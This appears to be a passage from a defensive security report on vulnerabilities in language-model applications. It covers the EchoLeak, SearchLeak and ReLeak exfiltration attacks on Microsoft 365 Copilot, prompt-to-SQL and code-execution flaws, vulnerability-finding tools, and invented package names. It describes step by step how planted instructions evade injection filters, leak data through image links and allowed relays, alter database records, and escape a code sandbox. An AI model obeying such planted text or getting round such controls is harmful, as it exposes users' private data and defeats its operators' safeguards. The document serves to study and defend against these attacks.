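The 41 qualifying records are 1.4% of the 2,888, but this share is a poor measure of the problem's size. The 230 components include general machine-learning software that never calls a language model, so many of the records could not have qualified. The dataset also leaves out commercial services, which fix many flaws without publishing a record, and it is weak evidence of how often attacks happen.

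### Why these flaws are hard to repair

Ma and colleagues then tested whether AI coding tools could repair the flaws. They paired each of five tools with four models, giving 20 combinations, though two of the tools could handle only Python. A repair counted as successful if the program still built, every attack in the tests failed, and the normal functions still worked. For the attacks, the researchers replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of having a live model produce them, so the experiment tests only the software downstream of a model that is assumed to have already failed.

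On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws, 10.8 percentage points below their success rate on the 75 flaws that don't need a model. Unsafe display was especially difficult. Fifteen of the 20 combinations repaired none of those cases, although there were at most four to try.

The gap may not be entirely due to the model's involvement. Without adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were about 42% lower for the 41 flaws, and adjusting for programming language, severity or year separately made little difference. When the researchers adjusted for all the factors together, the odds were only about 22% lower, and they report no margin of error for that figure. The official patches still suggest that these flaws are harder to repair, since the median patch changed 43 lines, compared with 14 for the others.

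Many failed repairs left normal functions working but did not stop every attack, while others stopped the attacks by breaking something useful. In one case, a program sent the model's SQL straight to a database, which let an attacker create files. The coding tool added a filter for dangerous keywords, but it also rejected harmless queries containing a name that matched a keyword. The human developers instead set the database to deny the dangerous operation itself. In another case, the tool cleaned the model's output in the main part of a chat program but missed a second route to the screen. The developers restored the cleaning step at the final point of display, which every message passes through.

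### Does the model create the vulnerability or carry it?

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian claim that a model usually doesn't create the underlying vulnerability but gives an attacker a way to reach a component that was already weak, such as a page that displays unsafe code. This agrees with MITRE's advice to record the older mistake instead of the prompt injection.

A password on TicketOracle's administrative interface would have protected it from all seven models, provided the assistant didn't have the password. In LiLCVE, 65.9% of the 41 flaws belong to familiar types of injection and execution weakness. Shi and colleagues found 53 vulnerabilities in MCP tool programs. In 81.13% of them, outside data flowed unchecked into a sensitive operation, a pattern programmers have known for decades.

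But Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian deliberately leave out attacks in which software runs code the model wrote. These attacks are the largest group in LiLCVE (20 of the 41 cases) and fit the claim least well. When a developer builds a product that runs code from a model, as in Red Hat's diagram example, there may have been no weak component beforehand. One can still call the result code injection, an old kind of mistake, but the developer made it by connecting the model.

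TicketOracle's administrative interface had no password, but outsiders could not send it requests until the developers switched on the assistant. The missing password was poor practice, though without the assistant it might have stayed harmless for years. The repair belongs in the interface, but saying that the assistant only carried the vulnerability understates its role in exposing the interface to outsiders.

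Because of this difference, the shop's engineers need to look both for flaws that an outsider could already have exploited and for things that were safe only because outsiders couldn't reach them, such as an internal page without a login or an order lookup that doesn't check who is calling it. If they think the assistant can only carry old vulnerabilities, they will look only for the first kind.

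## Loss of confidentiality through generated links, pages and files

The shop's customer records are safe partly because outsiders can't access the order database. But the assistant has access, and it writes text that browsers and other programs act on. That text can leak a customer's record even if nobody breaks into the database or steals a password.

### How displaying an answer can send data out

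The image link described earlier can leak data because a web address can hold almost any text, and most servers log the addresses that browsers request.

Suppose the clerk has been working through the morning's emails in one conversation, so the prompt still contains several customers' orders. An attacker's email arrives. Below an ordinary complaint, it directs the assistant to add a small picture to its summary and to put the previous customer's phone number in the picture's address, on a server that the attacker runs. The leak then takes four steps:

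1. The clerk asks for a summary, and the assistant writes one that includes the picture's address.
2. The shop's software turns the summary into a web page.
3. The clerk's browser finds the picture on the page and requests it from the attacker's server.
4. The server logs the request, including the phone number.

The picture doesn't have to exist for the data to leak. Browsers load images automatically, whereas an ordinary link would leak the same data only if the clerk clicked on it.

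One common defence is for the software to delete links and images that point outside the company before it displays an answer. Another is for the website to send the browser a content security policy, which lists the sites that the page may load images from. The attacker's server won't be on that list, but a listed site may offer a service that fetches other addresses on request, for instance to show a preview. The attacker can then have the browser ask the listed site to fetch an address on the attacker's server. The policy doesn't prevent this because it applies only to the browser's requests. Security engineers call this technique server-side request forgery.

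Researchers have repeatedly used relays of this kind against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for companies that use Microsoft's office software. Copilot can search an employee's mailbox, files and chats.

### EchoLeak, June 2025

Aim Labs, a security company's research group, found that a single email from any sender could get data out of Copilot. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack got past each safeguard.

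The first safeguard was a filter that Microsoft had trained to detect prompt injection. It let the email through because the researchers had worded the instructions as if they were for the employee who received it. For the attack to work, Copilot also had to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something else, so the researchers made it long and covered many everyday office subjects. Copilot's software removed links and images that pointed to outside sites, but it missed those written in an alternative way.

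The researchers still had to get past the content security policy. They first found a relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation from the attacker. They then found a Microsoft Teams service that worked as a relay without an invitation. The employee's browser contacted Teams, and Teams sent out a request with the private data in its address. The attacker's email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email as a source.

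Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack still required the employee to ask Copilot a question close enough to the email's contents for Copilot to retrieve the email.

Microsoft received a report of the flaw in January 2025 and fixed it in May, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). The fix was on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral also mention a change that strips images and the overlooked type of link from content that comes from outside. Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

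Ravia claims that EchoLeak was the first practical attack on a language model application that criminals could have used. Willison, a software developer, describes it on his blog as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes such leaks to a combination of private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. EchoLeak's newer element was that the victim didn't have to point the assistant at the hostile text.

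### SearchLeak, June 2026

A year later, Varonis, another security company, got data out of Copilot's enterprise search, this time using an attacker-controlled link. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that the link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that look for suspicious domains would not have blocked it. The address contained search text, which Copilot followed as instructions as soon as the page opened. In the demonstration, Copilot looked up an email and put its subject line, which contained a security code, into the address of an image.

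Microsoft's software was supposed to make the browser treat any markup in the answer as plain text, but it did this only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then.

The image's address pointed to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which Copilot's content security policy allowed. Bing's servers then fetched the attacker's address to analyse the image for Bing's search-by-image feature.

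The attack required one click from the victim, after which the attacker could reach everything that person could open through Copilot, including emails, meeting notes and shared files. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record from 4 June, lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, with no customer action required.

### Why SearchLeak has three severity ratings

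Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical" on its own scale but gave it 6.5 out of 10 (medium) under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the US vulnerability database, gave it 7.5 (high).

Microsoft and NIST agreed on seven of the eight inputs to the CVSS formula. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2026), the one difference is whether a user has to do something for the attack to work. Microsoft entered "required", while NIST entered "none" with the explanation "User Interaction not identified".

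For a flaw like this, the formula adds a number for impact to a number for exploitability and rounds up to one decimal place. The impact is 3.60 in both cases. Exploitability is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × u,

where the first three factors after 8.22 mean that the attack works over a network, is not complex and needs no account. The last factor, u, is 0.62 if a user has to act and 0.85 if not. Exploitability is therefore 2.84 with Microsoft's input and 3.89 with NIST's, and the totals round up to 6.5 and 7.5.

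Microsoft's input fits the attack better, because the victim had to click a link. NIST's analysts probably couldn't have known this. The change history in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a copy of the database entry, dates their score to 8 June, a week before Varonis published *SearchLeak* (2026), and Microsoft's one-sentence description of the flaw doesn't mention a link.

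The scores are also a poor guide to whether Copilot's flaws are becoming less serious. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, as Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) shows, which is much higher than its score for SearchLeak. But NIST scored the two flaws as equally severe, using the same inputs for SearchLeak as for EchoLeak, whose inputs are reproduced in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

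### ReLeak, December 2026

On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published three more ways to get data out of Copilot. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers used AI agents to generate and test hostile prompts. Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement, according to the Cato report quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

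All three attacks begin with an email that Microsoft's injection filter fails to stop. The employee only has to give Copilot a normal task that involves processing the email. The later steps differ by route.

In the image route, Copilot puts private data into the address of an image in its answer. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that the employee's browser loads the image automatically, and Bing then forwards the request to the attacker's server, much as in SearchLeak.

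In the document route, Copilot creates a file containing a web address that includes the private data, and saves it to the company's online storage. Microsoft's background software processes the new file and visits the address, possibly after the employee has closed the chat. The researchers did this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. A browser's content security policy can't block the request because the background software makes it, and a filter that checks only the displayed answer may miss the address.

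The third route uses Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python in a sandbox. Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. But TechRadar reports that Copilot could remove the settings that made programs in the sandbox use an intermediary. Without those settings, the code connected directly to the internet and sent the data itself. Microsoft gave this flaw a CVSS score of 8.6.

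Each of the three routes worked separately, so fixing one would have left the other two open. Cato didn't demonstrate them together. Microsoft fixed all three before Cato published its report. Cato said it knew of no affected customers, but a statement from Microsoft would be stronger evidence because Microsoft runs the service and can search its logs.

### Has Microsoft made too little progress?

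| Attack | What the attacker supplied | Safeguards that failed | What sent the data out | What the user did | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email | Injection filter, link removal, image policy | Microsoft Teams | Asked Copilot a question | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | A link to a Microsoft site | Output sanitising, image policy | Bing | Clicked the link | By 4 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | An email | Injection filter, image policy | Bing | Gave Copilot a task | 15 November 2026 |
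| ReLeak, documents | An email | Injection filter | File-processing software | Gave Copilot a task | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | An email | Injection filter, network block | Code in the sandbox | Gave Copilot a task | 17 September 2026 |

Cato's researchers conclude that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Bing is their best evidence. In 2025, Ravia published the list of sites from which Copilot's page could load images, which had nearly thirty distinct entries, including Bing. A year later Varonis used Bing as a relay, and Cato did so again before Microsoft fixed the problem in November. Cato may have used a different Bing function from Varonis, which would mean that Microsoft closed one relay on the site and left another open.

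According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Taler had reported a similar attack using instructions in a link on the consumer version of Copilot in August 2025. Microsoft fixed that version in January 2026, but the technique still worked on the enterprise search. Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak* similarly argued after the 2025 disclosure that the same techniques still worked almost a year after researchers had first made them public.

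The code sandbox had failed before. According to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, a reposted Japanese news report, the security company Rubrik told Microsoft in February 2026 about a way to escape it. Hidden instructions in an uploaded document could give an attacker a two-way connection to the victim's Copilot. The sandbox had no internet access, but the machine it ran on did. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in April.

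In its favour, Microsoft closed all five routes in the table before the researchers published them, without asking customers to do anything, and nobody has reported a victim. It published its SearchLeak record only "to provide further transparency", since customers had nothing to install, and published another record with the same title in May 2026. A company that records flaws in its own online services will seem to have more flaws than one that repairs them silently.

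Repairs may also be getting slightly faster. EchoLeak took about four months to fix. Microsoft received the ReLeak reports between 29 July and 20 August and finished the repairs between 17 September and 15 November, so each took at most about three and a half months.

On the available evidence, Microsoft has prevented known harm but has not fixed the cause. Its filter missed instructions that resembled ordinary office business in both 2025 and 2026. Cato is right about that, although it sells protection for AI systems and benefits when customers worry about them. The published attacks don't show whether Copilot has become easier or harder to attack, because researchers publish their successes and rarely report how many attempts failed. Copilot also has several ways to send data out, so Microsoft could greatly improve one defence and still lose data through a service it hadn't considered.

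A company that uses Copilot can't inspect these services itself. In the Bing route, the company would see normal browser traffic to Bing on its own network, while Microsoft's servers would send the request to the attacker.

### Markup that runs as script

An image's address can carry only the data that the model puts into it, but a script, which is code that the browser runs as part of a page, can read data the model never had, such as the token that keeps a user logged in. Getting a hostile script into someone else's page is called cross-site scripting.

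Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration on DeepSeek's chat website. The prompt contained an encoded script and asked the model to return only the decoded text. The website inserted the answer into the page without disabling the script, so the browser ran it. The script read the user's login token and cookies, which are small pieces of data that websites store in the browser. It only displayed them to the user, but a hostile script could send them to an attacker, who could then often use the account without a password.

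The attacker still needs a way to get the prompt into the victim's chat, for instance by persuading the victim to paste it. This is easier if the software saves the model's answers and shows them to other people. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian mention reports, support tickets and chat histories as places where a script could be stored, but they don't give a documented case.

Suppose the shop saves each of the assistant's summaries in a support ticket, and a customer's email gets the assistant to include a script in one of them. The script does nothing when the clerk reads the summary as plain text. When the manager later opens the ticket in a program that displays it as a web page, the script runs with the manager's login. If the manager can export the customer list, the script may be able to export it too.

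### An order lookup that doesn't check the customer

The chatbot described earlier as a case of the confused deputy disclosed other people's delivery addresses when someone asked about an order and gave its number. This required no hidden instructions, links or scripts. A filter that checks only the question can't detect the misuse, because the same question is legitimate when the order belongs to the person asking.

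The fault is in the lookup, which never checked whose order it was. Web developers call this an insecure direct object reference. If each answer took five seconds, someone could request 17,280 orders in a day by going through consecutive numbers in a single chat.

Telling the model in the system prompt to ask for the customer's name first would help only if the model always did so and could tell a true answer from a false one. The lookup should take the customer's identity from the website's login, not from the model's output, and return only that customer's orders. If the identity came from the model's output, an attacker could get the model to supply a different one.

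The problem is harder for the kitchen shop. Its clerk is allowed to see every order, so a check on the clerk's permissions would always succeed. But the assistant's reply goes to a customer, who is allowed to see only their own orders. The software therefore has to check the recipient's permissions as well as the clerk's.

### A file the clerk could open but didn't know about

Suppose the shop's manager saved a spreadsheet of salaries in a folder that every employee can open, and nobody noticed. Two years later, the clerk asks the assistant what supervisors earn, and the assistant finds the spreadsheet and summarises it.

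There is a good case that the assistant has not breached confidentiality. The clerk had permission to open the file and could have found it by browsing the folder. The assistant used no authority that the clerk lacked.

The manager, who never meant the clerk to read the salaries, would probably disagree. Before the shop had an assistant, the salaries were fairly safe because finding them took luck or effort. The assistant has removed that protection, even though no access rule has changed.

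Both points are reasonable, but the manager made the mistake by putting the file in the wrong folder. Any employee could then read it, with or without a language model. Under Red Hat's criterion, this would not be a vulnerability in the assistant, because its output gave the clerk nothing that the folder's permissions didn't already allow. Changing those permissions would fix the problem. If the shop only hid the folder from the assistant, the clerk could still open it.

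The same summary is a breach if the assistant searches with its own account and that account can open files the clerk can't, because the assistant has given the clerk information that the clerk isn't allowed to see under the shop's access rules. It is also a breach if the assistant puts the salaries into a reply to a customer. In SearchLeak, Copilot read only what the victim was allowed to read, and the breach occurred because the data went to somebody else.

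Many companies have files like this one. A product page from Varonis, which sells tools for finding them, quotes a 2025 report by the research firm Gartner that calls "combatting oversharing and permission sprawl" a top priority because of interest in Copilot. This advice helps Varonis sell its tools, but attacks like EchoLeak and ReLeak make it more urgent. An attacker whose email controls the clerk's assistant can read the salaries too, even without knowing that the spreadsheet exists.

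## Loss of integrity through generated code, queries and commands

An attacker who can read the salary spreadsheet through the clerk's assistant may also be able to change records, because the assistant can update the order database and run maintenance scripts. Many other applications give a model similar power by running the code it writes, because language models often get arithmetic wrong but can write a short program that gets it right. If the shop's manager asks for the average refund in March, the application can have the model write a program, then run it on the order table and display the result.

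That program runs with the application's permissions. The software that runs it would execute a program that changes every price just as it would one that averages refunds. An outsider whose words reach the prompt has some influence over the program, and with enough influence can make the shop's machine run code of their choice. Security engineers call this remote code execution. The intruder can then usually alter any record or file that the application can, and can change the answers that other users receive.

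### Two flaws, from input to effect

LangChain is a framework, meaning a collection of ready-made parts for building applications around a model. One part, called LLMMathChain, was a calculator, and it had a flaw recorded as CVE-2023-29374. Ma and colleagues use it as an example of generated code reaching a sink. The calculator worked in four steps:

1. A user typed a mathematical question in ordinary words.
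2. The calculator put the question into a prompt that asked the model for code.
3. The model wrote the code.
4. The calculator ran the code and returned the result.

An attacker only had to enter a non-mathematical request and get the model to write code for it. A calculator does not need to open files or contact other machines, but a general-purpose programming language can do both. The flaw is now mostly of historical interest, though several other frameworks copied or reinvented the design.

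CVE-2025-46725, a more recent flaw in the Langroid framework, affected LanceDocChatAgent, an agent that answers questions about documents. The model filled in a query plan with several fields, one of which held a calculation to perform on a table. Langroid passed that field to pandas, a widely used library for working with tables, which evaluated it as an expression. An attacker could induce the agent to put a hostile expression in the field, and evaluating it could run commands on the host machine.

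The second flaw is easier to overlook because the model seems to be filling in a form rather than writing a program. The hostile plan would have passed a check that every field was present and contained text, but whether a field is safe depends on how the software uses it afterwards.

### LLMSmith and the frameworks

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes LLMSmith, a tool for finding similar flaws in other frameworks. It searches a framework's source code for chains of function calls that connect the functions application developers use to operations that run code. It found 51 chains in 11 frameworks, and the researchers could use 44 of them to run code of their choice.

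Researchers counted 20 vulnerabilities in the frameworks, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one let an attacker read and write files. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 through a prompt, while the other three required a hostile file or a direct request to the software's web interface. One of the 20 was in Langroid's TableChatAgent. Like the separate component affected by CVE-2025-46725, it ran generated code without checking it.

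Auto-GPT was the only one of the 11 without a vulnerability in this count. It ran generated code in an isolated container, although other researchers had already found a way to escape it. PandasAI's developers had restricted what generated code could do, but the LLMSmith researchers bypassed those restrictions, as well as an earlier fix to LlamaIndex, which they bypassed through another software library.

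The researchers then tried to attack 51 applications that might use vulnerable components:

| Result | Applications |
|---|---|
| Tested | 51 |
| Appeared able to run code | 20 |
| Ran code for the attacker | 16 |
| Gave the attacker full control of the server | 14 |
| Also gave administrator rights | 4 |

One more application was open to SQL injection, so the researchers succeeded against 17 of the 51. That proportion may not hold for all such applications, because the researchers looked for likely targets. Also, 13 of the 34 failures were applications that didn't work properly. A more informative result, from the second and third rows, is that 16 of the 20 applications that appeared able to run code ran the attacker's code.

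The attacks succeeded against 58.3% of the applications with public source code and 11.1% of the others. Liu, Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to source code helping attackers. It probably does help, but they chose the public applications because these used vulnerable functions. Nine of the 27 others could not run code at all, compared with one of the 24 public ones, so the difference overstates how much keeping its code private protects a company.

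PandasAI surrounds each question with long instructions about the table. These instructions gave some accidental protection, because a short attack often had less effect inside all that text, but the researchers found ways to overcome them. A developer who shortened the prompt to save money might have made the application easier to attack without noticing.

### Instructions stored in a database record

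The shop's assistant writes database queries more often than it writes programs. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) studied this arrangement on a job-advertisement website they built for the purpose. Its assistant used LangChain to turn questions into SQL, and its database account could read and change everything.

The researchers tested two versions. The simple version could make one query per question, while the agent could make several. They ran each attack 30 times on GPT-3.5:

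| Attack | Rules in the prompt | Success, simple version | Success, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | None | 100% | 100% |
| Change a user's record | None | 100% | 100% |
| Read the whole table of users | None | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table | Never change data | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data | Only show users their own data | 100% | 100% |
| Falsify an answer through a stored record | Restricted | 100% | 60% |
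| Change a user's email address through a stored record | Restricted | Not possible | 100% |

Attacking the unrestricted assistant took no skill, since an attacker could ask in plain English for a phone number to be changed and the model would write the SQL. Rules in the prompt stopped the first, obvious attempts but not more elaborate ones.

The last attack is the most worrying for the shop because the attacker never talks to the assistant:

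1. The attacker posts a job advertisement with instructions for the assistant in its description, and the database stores the description as ordinary text.
2. Another user asks the assistant what jobs are available.
3. The agent queries the database, and the advertisement enters the prompt with the other results.
4. The model writes an update that replaces a chosen person's email address with the attacker's, and the database carries it out.
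5. The agent queries the advertisements again and answers the original question, leaving out the planted one.

The attacker can now try to take over that person's account, for instance by asking the website to send a new password to the changed address. The user who asked about jobs received a normal answer, so they have no reason to complain.

In the shop, the instructions could sit in an order's delivery notes for weeks until a clerk asks the assistant about that order. The database log would then show an update from the assistant's account during its conversation with the clerk, who had done nothing wrong. To find the cause, the engineers would need a record of what the assistant had read as well as what it had written.

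The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes the model's answers nearly the same each time, so the 100% success rate in 30 runs mainly shows that these particular attacks were repeatable. It is much weaker evidence of how often a differently worded attack would work.

Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six other models. Five of the seven models, including GPT-3.5, were reliable enough to run both versions of the assistant. The stored-record attack failed with GPT-4 but changed the email address with the other four, though the answers from PaLM 2 and Llama 2 also showed signs of what had happened. All of these models are from 2023, and the TicketOracle experiment described earlier shows that some newer ones resist comparable attacks much better. But the update would have failed with any model if the website had used a database account that could only read advertisements.

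### Finding the flaws automatically

LLMSmith's search shows that the code contains a path to a dangerous operation, but someone still has to write a prompt that gets a model to send the attacker's text along it. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentFuzz, a tool that automates this step using fuzzing, which tests software by running it on many generated inputs and watching for failures.

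Ordinary fuzzing tools make small, often random changes to structured data such as image files. This works badly on an agent because a garbled sentence usually won't lead the model to call any particular tool. AgentFuzz therefore starts from a dangerous operation and finds the functions that lead to it. A language model then reads the functions' names and writes requests likely to make the agent use them. AgentFuzz runs the agent on these requests and scores each one on how close the program came to the operation and how well the request's meaning fits the tool. It rewrites the best requests and tries again until one triggers the flaw or the search ends.

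The researchers tested 20 popular open-source agents that people can use over the web. They found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of them, and the flaws have received 23 CVE numbers. Under certain conditions, one agent's tool for searching documents and checking permissions evaluated part of the search text as Python code. The attacker's request looked like an ordinary search, so a filter for dangerous topics would have had little to detect.

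Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian discuss another of these flaws, in which an agent passed the model's answer straight to a template engine. Template engines fill in the blanks in standard documents, such as the customer's name at the top of a letter. Many can also evaluate expressions inside the template, so an answer containing the right syntax could run a command on the server. The developer of an agent that produces letters this way may not realise that it can run code.

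AgentFuzz had no false alarms, because it reports a flaw only after triggering it. But it has to run each agent, which makes it hard to use on thousands of programs. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, went back to analysing source code. It treats a model's output as tainted and follows it to 236 kinds of sensitive operation. A language model then discards the paths where an outsider can't influence the prompt or where the program checks the output adequately.

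They applied this to 4,772 public repositories, each containing both a connection to a model and at least one sensitive operation. The tool reported 101 suspicious paths in 75 projects:

| What the model's output could reach | Paths |
|---|---|
| Execution of code or commands | 74 |
| Reading or writing files | 15 |
| Requests to other machines | 9 |
| Email | 2 |
| A database query | 1 |

Only 1.6% of the repositories had a reported path, a far more encouraging result than LLMSmith's for 51 applications. The survey covered any project with the necessary components, whereas LLMSmith's researchers were looking for targets. But the survey's tool handles only Python and can miss paths, especially when a program chooses its functions while running. It found 27 of 35 known flaws (77.1%).

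Some of the alarms are also wrong. When the researchers evaluated the tool's components, its full version raised 114 alarms, of which 78 were correct. The researchers reported 40 issues to the projects' maintainers, who confirmed seven and fixed five. The other 33 may include false alarms, but volunteers who maintain free software don't always answer such reports, so there could be more than seven real flaws.

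Each of these studies found that the earlier tools performed poorly. The AgentFuzz researchers report 33 times the precision of LLMSmith, which implies that only about 3% of LLMSmith's alarms were correct in their test. In the 2026 study, AgentFuzz found seven of the 35 known flaws and LLMSmith found 17. Both older tools failed to set up and run many of the programs automatically, so the comparison partly measures ease of installation. The test set also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet. The shop's engineers could reasonably use any of these tools to find mistakes, but a clean result from one would be weak evidence that the shop's software is safe.

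### Coding assistants

Coding assistants normally change files, so unwanted changes are harder to spot. The shop's engineers might let one read a bug report, edit the website's code and run the tests. Anyone who can submit a bug report can then supply text to a model that writes to the shop's files.

When an assistant edits a file, only the text changes at first, and the later effects depend on what the file is for. New program code runs the next time somebody starts the program. New editor settings may alter which actions the editor carries out without asking. The assistant may also change the instructions for the build pipeline, the automated process that tests, packages and releases a program. The pipeline will then run the new commands, perhaps an hour later on another machine that holds the passwords for publishing to customers.

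One common precaution is to confine the assistant to a single folder. He et al. describe how this failed in gpt-engineer, a program that lets a model choose which files to edit and then applies the edits. The program checked that every file path began with the name of the permitted folder. But a path can contain steps that lead back out of a folder, and the program checked the path before the operating system worked out where it led. In a demonstration, the researchers got the model to create a file outside the permitted folder.

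The researchers found another weak check in AnyNode, an add-on for ComfyUI, which people use to build workflows by connecting boxes on a screen. AnyNode has a model write Python code for a box, then runs it. It rejected code that used functions on a forbidden list, but the list left out other functions that could also write files. They recommend either permitting only a short list of safe operations or running the code in a sandbox.

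Researchers demonstrated both flaws, and neither case shows that a criminal used them. The cases are useful because the developers had anticipated the danger and added a check that could still be bypassed. In gpt-engineer, the check was applied to the text of the path instead of its destination. In AnyNode, it covered only a few dangerous names, although the language offers many ways to do the same thing.

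Large companies' products have had failures in this area too, including the Microsoft flaw mentioned earlier, CVE-2025-62453, which let an authorised attacker bypass a security feature in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. The flaw was rated moderate in severity, but that rating doesn't account for the value of what a programmer's computer can reach. An engineer at the shop may be able to change the live website, so a bypass on that engineer's machine could matter more to the shop than a more severe flaw on the clerk's.

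### Insecure code that nobody asked for

A coding assistant can damage integrity even when everyone involved means well. The vulnerable search page described earlier, for example, came from an ordinary request by the shop's own engineers.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes the Wheel*, measured how often models make such mistakes when they write whole programs. The programs were Chrome extensions, which must keep web pages away from private data such as cookies and browsing history. The researchers wrote 140 descriptions of extensions, gave them to nine models up to 12 times each, and told the models that the result should work correctly and securely. They then used an analysis tool to check the programs for dangerous data flows.

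| Model | Descriptions that led to vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 29% |
| o3-mini | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% |

The published table gives 50% for Llama 3.1 and 40% for DeepSeek-V3, but the results for the ten extension categories imply the reverse, so the two figures are swapped above.

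This correction affects the conclusion by Liu, Pan and colleagues that advanced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did worse than simpler ones. By the measure in the table, DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. Another reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, had the best result. The researchers base their conclusion on other counts, in which DeepSeek-R1 produced the most vulnerable extensions (277) and o3-mini had the most vulnerabilities per description. Reasoning didn't guarantee secure code, but the evidence that it makes code less secure is weak.

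The percentages appear to count a description as vulnerable if any attempt at it produced a vulnerable extension. If all 12 attempts at every description had produced something the tool could analyse, DeepSeek-R1's 277 vulnerable extensions would be about 16% of 1,680 programs. That is still a lot of insecure programs, but much less than half.

The researchers took their descriptions from extensions that earlier studies had found to be vulnerable, so a random selection of extensions would probably give lower rates. The analysis tool looks for dangerous flows of data but does not test whether anyone could exploit them. In earlier work, it detected these flows with a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 99.2%.

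More importantly, all nine models are from 2024 or early 2025, even though the study appeared in 2026. Liu, Pan and colleagues also summarise older research, in which Pearce and colleagues found potential vulnerabilities in 40% of 1,689 programs from an early GitHub Copilot, and a later study found that newer versions had reduced the rate by 25%. Models have become much better at programming since then, so rates of 40% or 50% are a poor guide to the models that programmers use in late 2026. That improvement doesn't establish how secure their code is, because a program can pass every test of its normal functions and still contain a flaw.

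### Invented package names

Programmers usually install some of the code they need as packages, which other people publish in public collections called registries. A model that writes code has to name the packages its code needs, and sometimes it produces a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist.

At first the invented package name does no harm. The shop's engineer tries to install the package and gets an error because the registry has nothing under that name. But many registries let anyone publish under an unused name, so an attacker who notices that models keep producing the same invented name can publish a hostile package under it. The next engineer who follows the same advice installs that package, and its code runs on the engineer's machine or, later, on the shop's server.

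Attackers have long registered misspelled versions of popular package names and waited for programmers to mistype them. A name invented by the model requires no typing mistake, and it may look more sensible than many real ones. The attacker doesn't have to send anything to the model or the shop.

The danger depends on how often a model repeats an invented name. A name that a model produces only once is useless to an attacker because nobody else will try to install it. But if a name appears in one of every 2,000 answers to a common question, and programmers ask that question 100,000 times, they will receive the name about 50 times. The overall rate of invented names is therefore a poor measure of the risk without data on how often the same names recur.

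An engineer can defend against this by checking an unfamiliar package's age, its publisher and how many projects use it before installing it. These are better evidence than the package's existence, since an attacker may have registered the name. An agent that installs packages by itself skips these checks unless its developers build them in.

### Don't people write insecure code too?

A vulnerability rate for generated code means little without a rate for the code that people would have written instead. Programmers were building SQL injection flaws into websites long before language models could write a query. If a company would otherwise have hired a hurried beginner, the model's code may well be safer.

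The Chrome study can't supply that rate because the researchers deliberately chose vulnerable extensions as the basis for its descriptions. Comparing the resulting 100% with the models' 19% to 50% therefore doesn't show whether models write safer code than people.

A fair comparison of code written by people and by models would give both the same tasks, chosen without knowing which side tends to fail at them, and examine all the programs with the same method. The reviewers shouldn't know who wrote each program. Only working programs should count, since an unfinished one may have few flaws because it does very little. Each side should also be allowed its normal habits, such as code review, which professional programmers get from colleagues and models can also do. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, lists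 finding known vulnerabilities and suggesting repairs among the uses of language models.

Most companies are in practice choosing between programmers with an assistant and programmers without one. Perry and colleagues compared these two groups in a user study that Liu, Pan and colleagues summarise. The programmers with an assistant wrote more insecure code and were more confident that it was secure. Their overconfidence may matter more than the insecure code, because programmers who trust their code are less likely to check it. The study used an early assistant, and a better model might lead programmers to write more secure code than they would without one. It is less clear that it would reduce overconfidence, since better code also gives people more reason to stop checking.

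Even if models make mistakes at the same rate as people, the total could rise. If the shop's engineers use an assistant to produce twice as much code with the same rate of flaws per line, they produce twice as many flaws, with no more people to review the code. Many companies may also ask the same model for the same kind of page and get the same mistake, which would let an attacker reuse one method against all of them.

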